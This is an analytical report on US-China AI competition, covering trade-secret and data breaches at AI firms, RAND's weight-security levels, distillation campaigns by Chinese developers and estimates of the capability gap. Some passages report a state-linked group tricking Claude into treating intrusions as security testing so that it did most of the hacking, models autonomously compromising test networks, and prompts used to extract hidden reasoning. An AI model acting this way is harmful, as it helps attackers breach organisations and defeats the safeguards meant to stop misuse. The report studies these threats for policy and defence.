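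The US government still treats the case as a matter between states. On 19 October it sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the Beijing start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related partnerships, as VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports. The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or profit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so officials did not need to show the link to the Chinese state that prosecutors had failed to prove.

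The case is good evidence that an employee could copy secrets from one of the world's richest technology companies for about a year, but poor evidence that Beijing directs such thefts. A state can still gain from thefts it never ordered. If Zhisuan had built its supercomputer and sold time on it to a Chinese ministry, China would have gained much the same capability as if a spy had taken the files. Ding maintained that he never managed to pass the secrets on, and prosecutors did not have to show that anyone in China had used them.

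### OpenAI's internal messages

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took what Toner describes as proprietary information about how the company develops its technology. Algorithmic secrets can be short enough to fit in a forum post, which makes a staff forum a good place to look for them.

Cade Metz of The New York Times revealed the OpenAI breach in July 2024. The hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

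OpenAI's belief that the hacker was a private individual is the only public evidence about who was responsible, and the company had an interest in a reassuring answer. The belief may well be right, but a private hacker can also sell what he finds. Nobody has said publicly which research ideas the messages contained or whether a competitor ever used them.

### Mercor's training data

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026, hackers got into Mercor's systems by tampering with LiteLLM, a free program that thousands of companies used. Mercor confirmed the breach, which may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

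The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own exposure. They had reason to worry about more than the data itself, because a developer's orders to a supplier show what the developer is trying to teach its models, and one supplier holds orders from several competitors.

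It is unclear how much of this the hackers got. Toner said they had seized four terabytes, much of which could probably help to train advanced models. But *AI's Dirty Secret Exposed*, published by the privacy-compliance firm Captain Compliance, lists roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Most of the rest was the source code of Mercor's platform. That leaves little room for customers' data, but text files are small. Four billion tokens, enough to distil a reasoning model, would fit into about 16 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the total.

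Lapsus$, a criminal group that extorts companies, claimed responsibility for the breach, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). No public evidence ties the breach to a state, although a state could buy the files from the thieves.

Kannegieter argues in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the Mercor breach could affect the competition between the two countries, because expert data is a main source of America's lead. However, Chinese developers can already buy such data. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, citing Forbes, reported in August that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend roughly $500 million a year with American data companies, according to an estimate by two entrepreneurs in the business. It also reported that Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese customers. If the $500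 million estimate is roughly right, Chinese developers have little reason to steal ordinary expert data. They have more reason to steal the data Mercor made to order for OpenAI or Anthropic, which it presumably can't sell to anyone else.

### No confirmed theft of weights

The International AI Safety Report reported no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The incidents reported since then were of other kinds. Halborn, a security company, says in *Explained* (2026) that in April 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model and Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The users could ask Mythos questions, but Halborn does not report that they copied its weights.

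Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 Meta trusted approved researchers with its first Llama model, and within days a recipient broke that trust by posting the weights online for anyone to download. The model was much less capable than the best models of the time.

The lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence that none has happened if such thefts usually come to light. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and that 70% of such thefts would stay secret. The lack of a confirmed case should lower their estimate only to about 23%. If they think only 20% of thefts would stay secret, it should fall to about 8%.

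The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for criminals, because they make money by selling what they took or threatening to publish it. Lapsus$, for example, publicly claimed the Mercor breach. A foreign intelligence service would try hard to keep a theft secret. The absence of known thefts is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals haven't stolen a frontier model, but much weaker evidence that states haven't.

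Victims also keep quiet about breaches. OpenAI's became public more than a year later, when a newspaper revealed it. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But they may never notice a theft, they judge for themselves whether it matters, and the attorney general can allow a delay for national security.

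*AI Security Priorities*, a study by RAND and the security company Irregular, drew on more than 20 experts and says they consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI. The study names no incidents. Irregular sells security testing to AI developers, as the study discloses, so it stands to gain if they take the threat seriously.

Witnesses told the House Intelligence Committee much the same on 21 July 2026, at a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that a Chinese intelligence service choosing its targets today would be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had fallen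 far behind, partly because the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies.

Defense One noted that the White House had told security agencies to help protect American AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence programme like the one it ordered for quantum computing. The witnesses at the hearing were former officials giving their judgement of what China wants, and Defense One reported no new case from it. Their judgement is plausible, given how valuable a stolen model would be to a state, but it does not show that any such theft has succeeded.

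### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, set out five levels of security for a developer's weights. It defined each level by the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
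| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

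The steps between levels are large because the attackers differ in their methods as well as their budgets. An amateur uses published tools against whatever the company has left open. A state agency can also recruit employees, intercept communications and tamper with equipment before the company receives it. Nevo and colleagues counted 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights, and a developer is vulnerable if it fails to block even one.

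They judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that a developer would probably need help from the government's security agencies to do so. Toner cites the study's finding that developers could immediately improve their security in many areas, but would need large investments over a longer period to resist more sophisticated attackers.

When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it said they should stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and states that singled out the company from that claim. This is roughly RAND's level 3 without protection against the most dangerous insiders.

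In 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still described the leading developers as facing state threats "that exceed what any single company can address alone". Its experts ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important need. They also wanted hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a model is running, and tamper-proof modules to hold the weights. A developer that already had level 5 security would not need most of these measures.

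Ding's theft needed only level 3 resources because he already had a pass and a password. Developers have since had strong reasons to watch their staff more closely, but they have also hired quickly, and a foreign service might recruit any researcher who can work with the weights.

### How AI makes break-ins cheaper

RAND's levels assume that a better attack takes more skilled people and more money. AI weakens that assumption because a model can do much of a skilled hacker's work. It can look for weaknesses in a network, try to exploit them and use any access it gains to go further, without a human choosing the steps.

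Britain's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can hack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network, unaided, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on that network. The institute had hardened it and planted no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, well within the budget of RAND's amateur.

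The $168 figure doesn't show what it would cost to break into OpenAI, because the simulated network had no active defenders, whereas a real company has staff who can notice an intruder and shut off access. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. To steal model weights, a real thief would also have to get several terabytes out of the company unnoticed.

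Even so, a low price lets an attacker make many attempts. If each attempt cost $168 and had only a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000 and have a 95% chance of at least one success. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they would not be against a single company, because the first few failures would alert its security staff. The calculation fits an attacker who tries many suppliers and contractors and needs only one of them to be careless. Mercor's customers were exposed in this way.

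In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. Safeguards did not stop the attackers at first because they had tricked the model into treating the job as legitimate security testing, but Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts. Outsiders have to take most of Anthropic's report on trust.

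Someone who stole the weights would face neither obstacle. A stolen model that is good at hacking could therefore help with the next theft, which gives states another reason to want it.

In the earlier invented example, the theft had a 30% chance of success, cost $50 million and gained the thief $160 million on average. If AI made the operation free, the expected gain would rise to $210 million. If AI instead raised the chance of success to 40%, the expected gain would rise to $330 million. A state that can already afford good hackers therefore benefits more from better attacks than from cheaper ones. Price matters more to a small country or a criminal group, which may never have had good hackers.

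### What AI does for defenders

Developers can use the same models to attack their own networks every night for about what the institute paid. Unlike an intruder, they have the source code and know how the network is set up. A frontier developer can also use its newest model on its own defences before anyone else has access to it.

*AI Security Priorities* says AI can review code and spot unusual activity faster than human analysts could alone. This could also help against insiders, since a program can find patterns such as a year of uploads to a personal account. At the House hearing, Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said AI would also change how agencies detect human spies.

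But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to repair it on every affected machine without breaking anything. *AI Security Priorities* also warns that developers are using AI to write code faster than people can check it, which may add new weaknesses as fast as old ones are fixed. AI agents that work inside a company need access to its systems, so an attacker who misleads one gains some of the advantages of an insider.

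Nobody has measured which side gains more overall. In the invented example, if better defences cut the chance of success from 30% to 20%, the thief would lose $10 million on average.

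## Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a copier sends questions to a model sold to the public and trains another model on the answers. This requires neither an insider nor a break-in. As Toner told the Senate, nobody can steal a whole model this way, because the copier never gets the weights. The copier does get training data, some of which would be slow and expensive to produce by other means.

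### How distillation works

The developer of the weaker model, called the student, first collects questions. To make the student better at programming, the developer needs many programming problems, preferably ones the student still gets wrong. The developer sends these to the stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the answers. It then filters the answers, for example by running each program the teacher wrote and deleting those that fail. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining answers, adjusting the student's weights to make the teacher's answer to each question more likely, one fragment of text at a time.

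Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A cheaper OpenAI model translated them, and the researchers used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Commercial developers use far more. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, puts a typical dataset at around a million questions and says that finding good questions is now often the hardest part.

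Google researchers developed an earlier form of distillation in 2015, in which the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose the teacher gives three words 70%, 20% and 10%. If the student's developer can see those numbers, it can train the student to minimise

**−(0.7 log a + 0.2 log b + 0.1 log c)**

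where a, b and c are the student's own probabilities for the three words. This is smallest when they equal the teacher's. But a customer normally sees only the word the teacher chose. If it chose the first, the developer can only minimise −log a, which pushes the student towards that word and reveals nothing about how good the other two were. The copier therefore has to make up in volume for what it can't see.

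A teacher model's reasoning is often more useful than its final answer, because the student model can learn the method from it. Many American developers therefore hide the reasoning, and they accuse Chinese companies of finding prompts that reveal it anyway. Lambert thinks the answers would be very hard to train on without the reasoning. He also says that training on such text is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. Their doing so suggests this but doesn't prove it, since the public internet also contains a lot of text that Claude wrote.

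### Cleaning data and grading answers

A stronger model can help train a weaker one without supplying any answers. It can clean training data by removing duplicates, junk and solutions with subtle mistakes. It can also score the weaker model's repeated attempts at a task during reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely.

A simple program can grade a student model's arithmetic, but other work is harder to grade. CNAS gives the example of checking whether a large piece of software still does everything it should after the student has rewritten it in another programming language. Only a very capable model can check this. A developer that sends its student's work to Claude for grading may receive only a score from Claude.

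Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert doubts that it did so on a scale that mattered, because the number of queries was small and the best American models are too expensive to use for grading a full training run.

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, according to Toner. The loss of quality can be small. Epoch AI notes that people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models into their own versions.

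American companies distil each other's models too. Sokhansanj reports Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a June letter to two senators in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in just over six weeks.

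In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated how much text the February figures represent. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and arrived at 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The table applies the same assumption to all four companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption |
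|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding, using software tools | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 288 to 720 billion |

For comparison, Lambert's team trained its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens of this kind, and he thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. MiniMax's share alone could therefore have noticeably improved a model.

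The effect of DeepSeek's share is harder to judge. Lambert calls it negligible. CNAS writes that even if the three companies in the February report had split the tokens, each share would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek used at the same stage of training R1. An equal split of Lambert's total gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times as many, or about one order of magnitude. The split was also very unequal, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's dataset. But a few billion tokens is not obviously negligible, since Epoch AI found that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. DeepSeek's actual share was probably below a few billion, because grading an answer takes less text than a long programming session.

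Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data. Some accounts led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If the records are accurate, they are strong evidence of who was using the accounts.

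The numbers are weaker evidence of what the answers were for. Programmers at a Chinese company who used Claude for their daily work would also generate many exchanges about code. Anthropic says the prompts differed from normal use because they were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills, but outsiders can't inspect the logs. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from a Washington think tank that favours stronger defences, calls the numbers allegations that nobody has independently verified.

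Other American companies have made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not name the company behind it.

The best evidence independent of the accusers comes from Chinese researchers' publications. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese models on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Chinese defence research has therefore drawn directly on American models, although a paper or patent doesn't show that the armed forces use the resulting models.

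On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and said the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing about the campaigns would not mean the government directed them, and that the agencies called even its awareness only likely.

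### American models released too late

The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1. But six of them came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so they can't have helped to train the original versions. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The last three also fall outside the agencies' own period.

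An innocent explanation is that answers from GPT-5 could have gone into a late version of V3, which DeepSeek was still revising at the end of 2025. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions under the same names. When the US government tested its models in 2025, for example, the most secure was R1-0528, a later version of R1 numbered for 28 May (NIST, 2025).

However, that explanation weakens another of the agencies' arguments, that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on the original V3, published before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek could have used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are on the list and were available in time, but the agencies don't say how much of the data came from them.

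The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say the company used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, its strongest model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to have affected K3, though it could help a later model.

These errors make the advisory an unreliable source on which American models' answers went into which Chinese model, and the claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development depends on that information. The errors do not show that the campaigns never happened, and Anthropic's account of them rests on the company's own records.

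### How much distillation contributes

The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS argues more carefully that these are capable companies in a very competitive market, and that they would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation were not helping them. This is a persuasive argument that distillation is useful, but companies also spend heavily on useful things that are not central.

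CNAS adds that Chinese researchers have themselves spoken of depending on shortcuts, and that China's industry for supplying expert training data is less developed. The second point is weaker if Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, as the estimate reported in August suggests.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner largely agrees with them.

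The timing also counts against the official's claim. According to SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's general capability index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe, and the gap grew during it. Chinese developers may have been distilling quietly before late 2024, and the gap might have grown more without distillation. Still, the figures fit poorly with the known campaigns being the main cause.

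Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that when developers train a reasoning model, distilled answers mostly give the student model a starting point, and the large improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning. At that stage the student has to learn from its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they contain steps the student would not have taken and omit the mistakes it makes.

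The starting point can still matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose a student model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and its developer can run 64 attempts at each problem. The student will succeed at least once on only about 0.6% of the problems, and it will have no success to learn from on the rest. If distilled examples raise its success rate to 5%, it will succeed at least once on about 96% of the problems.

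Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning needs some early successes, but says that getting them rarely holds a developer back. A developer can have the student model generate many answers, keep the best, train it on those and repeat. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with no examples to start from, although the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic. Millidge says the harder problems are building varied practice tasks and grading them reliably, and that a company has to solve those itself.

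The alternatives Millidge describes use more compute, which Chinese developers are short of. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query gets an American model to solve a difficult problem, and the Chinese team can then reuse the solution for as long as it likes. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone, and much easier to arrange than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. So distillation may save a great deal of compute overall even if it isn't essential to any one step.

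Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. When DeepSeek used R1's answers to train small Qwen models, their scores on a set of difficult science questions rose to a level that would otherwise have taken several times as much pretraining compute. On a set of maths problems, the saving was a hundredfold or more. The large gap between these results suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability. From these and a few other cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation might let a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less compute, but would not make up for having only a tenth of a competitor's compute.

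Very small student models also lose much of their teacher's ability, as R1's did. The comparison with Claude is loose, because DeepSeek could train on R1's full reasoning, whereas a company that distils Claude has only what it can extract from a model designed to conceal its reasoning.

Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time, as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He thinks it helps most when a developer moves into a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. Researchers who build open models have had trouble switching to the strongest teacher models, and sometimes get better results from a smaller one. A Chinese company with millions of Claude's answers therefore may not have acquired Claude's abilities.

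Lambert and Millidge know the technique from practice, but they also have a stake in it, since Lambert's team and Zyphra both train on other models' answers. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it argues for tighter chip controls. Its claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models supports that argument, since the progress would otherwise suggest that the controls were failing.

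Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, is more optimistic. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said in September, as Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. A company that only distilled would find it hard to overtake the developer it copied, but one that adds its own training can produce a model better than the original. Lambert believes this has already happened inside Anthropic, where a version of the smaller Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 were closer to Bessent's view, warning that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs, which is roughly what happened to East German industry.

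Toner's position is the most convincing on this evidence. Distillation saves Chinese developers compute and probably time, especially in skills such as programming, but the agencies have not shown that it is central to those developers' work.

### Why no outsider can settle the question

As CNAS noted, the decisive experiment would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. An analyst would need the model as it was before training on that data, the rest of the developer's private training data, and the distilled answers, whose traces are scattered among several American companies. The developer has all three but no reason to publish the result. Even with all three, a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

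Comparing finished models gives only weak evidence of distillation. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, because programming and science may be easier to copy through questions and answers. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers had concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

Experiments can show what distillation does for a small model, but the results may not apply to a large one, and the methods keep changing. A rough test would be to cut off Chinese companies' access to American models and see whether their progress slowed, but other things would change at the same time. For example, Washington announced further limits on China's access to chips in November 2026, so a slowdown after that could come from the chip limits or from the loss of access to models.

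### Whether it is theft

Sokhansanj argues that ordinary answers aren't secret, and that if every breach of a company's terms counted as theft, the word would have no limit. He also objects to making the answers property, because AI companies would then control what other people do with text that nobody at those companies wrote. The companies themselves have learned from published research, free software and the writing of millions of people.

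The contrary argument is strongest for things that a developer does keep from its customers. Toner suggests that if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data, a court might treat this as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Suppose Anthropic pays experts to solve thousands of tax problems and trains Claude on their solutions. A competitor that gives Claude similar problems may get similar solutions without paying any experts. But it would have Claude's solutions rather than the experts' originals, and a judge might see that as reverse engineering, which the law allows.

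Hidden reasoning might also qualify as a trade secret. In July, Sokhansanj saw no evidence that distillers had obtained it. The agencies have since listed the extraction of reasoning among the companies' tactics, and OpenAI had earlier accused DeepSeek of taking its models' reasoning. But Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. That text is new and may not match anything Anthropic had concealed. A trade-secret claim would be much stronger if a company could show that the copier had the hidden text itself.

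The way the copiers got access is easier to condemn than the copying. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer that buys access through a reseller under a false name has evaded that restriction before it even uses the model. Sokhansanj cites a case in which defendants used a public website but entered other people's credentials to reach protected records, and a federal appeals court upheld their convictions for computer fraud. He wants prosecutors to concentrate on that kind of conduct.

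Economic espionage would be even harder to prove, because prosecutors would need to show both that a trade secret was involved and that the accused intended or knew that the Chinese state would benefit. Showing that the government knew what its companies were doing would not establish this. Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation in its documents to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but that the documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

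China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and without legal basis, the state-run Global Times reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The newspaper complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. The foreign ministry said China's progress came from its own "technological self-reliance and strength".

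The commerce ministry had also accused American companies of the same practice, saying in July that "many" of them had distilled Chinese models, in a statement quoted in CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). This is quite likely true, but it is a weak defence, because DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that allows distillation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it for competing models. The charge of a double standard would have more force if the American agencies claimed that distillation was wrong in itself, but they call it "legitimate and useful" in AI research.

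The two governments were closer in private than their public statements suggest. Reuters reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended the technique but said they were open to acting where it did amount to theft, though they made no concrete commitments. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment on the advisory.

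This legal uncertainty makes distillation attractive to a follower. A method that yields much less than outright theft can still earn more if it nearly always works and the punishment is light. In the earlier hypothetical example, stealing a technology outright had a 30% chance of success and an average gain of $160 million. Suppose distillation brings the follower only one month closer to the leader and saves only 10% of its development cost, but works 90% of the time, costs $20 million, and carries a 50% chance of a $100 million penalty. The average gain is then $200 million.

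## How far the followers are behind

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones in 2026 range from about one to nine months. Most of the careful estimates fall between four and eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from how analysts convert test scores into months.

### From test scores to months

No single test covers everything a model can do, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which comes from school exams, estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models scored on different tests. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 150 points.

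An analyst can measure the American lead in months by taking a Chinese model's score and finding when American companies reached it. In Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, had 157.3 points. That falls between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March), so American companies reached K3's level 4.4 to 5.3 months before Moonshot did.

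Epoch AI made a similar calculation for each day up to December 2025, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. Since 2023 every model at the frontier had been American, and Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4.

The same gap in score can mean very different gaps in time. DeepSeek's V2 model was 3 points behind the best American model when it was released in May 2024, and R1 was again 3 points behind in January 2025. But V2 matched a level that OpenAI had reached 14 months earlier, while R1 came five weeks after the full version of o1, which was slightly better. The best American score had barely risen in the year after GPT-4, so a small gap in points meant a long gap in time. By January 2025 American scores were rising much faster. Epoch AI puts the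 rate at 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024.

These backward-looking calculations measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) also estimated how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the trend in Chinese scores suggested that a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, a gap of 11 months. That is about twice the backward-looking figure for K3, but it is a forecast with a margin of error of several months.

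### Why eight points came out as four months

Epoch AI also compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The open models trailed by 8 points on average, and by four months. At a rate of 14 points a year, however, an 8-point gap should equal about seven months of progress.

Most of the difference comes from a generous definition of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The remaining month or so is small enough that it could be because models improve in jumps rather than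 smoothly.

Six months is a better estimate of how long an open model takes to really match a closed one. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet the figure for open-weight models looks much shorter than the seven-month average for Chinese ones. The generous rule helps explain this difference, as does the fact that the two figures cover different periods.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier and performed like GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old.

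The results varied a lot by subject:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (mostly private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Fixing bugs in real software (public) | 81% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (one of three tests) | 100% | 97% |

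CAISI combined its results into a rating, much as Epoch AI does, and gave each of the five subjects equal weight. GPT-5.5 got 1260 and V4 got 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds were

**3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5**

times as high. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1, so GPT-5.5's are 12.5 and it succeeds about 93% of the time. On an easy task that V4 solves 96% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.7% of the time. The same difference in ability can therefore look like 43 percentage points on a hard test and 4 on an easy one.

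CAISI is an American agency, so it might favour tests on which a Chinese model does badly. It says it committed to its tests before seeing the results, though outsiders can't check the private tests. Epoch AI's index eases this concern somewhat, since it puts V4 at 149.2, just below GPT-5.

However, V4 may not have been China's best model. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and Epoch AI gives it 151.0 points, which puts it five to six and a half months behind. The eight-month figure is well supported for DeepSeek but probably too long for China as a whole.

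CAISI's next assessment of a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter gap. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as the six-month-old GPT-5.2 and similar in hacking to the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai again claimed a smaller gap, placing the model's coding between two versions of Claude that were no more than two months old. But on CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6.

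### Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July set off a dispute over whether China had caught up. Axios ran an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead*. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, ranked K3 above the newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at coding web pages. In Arena's text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less.

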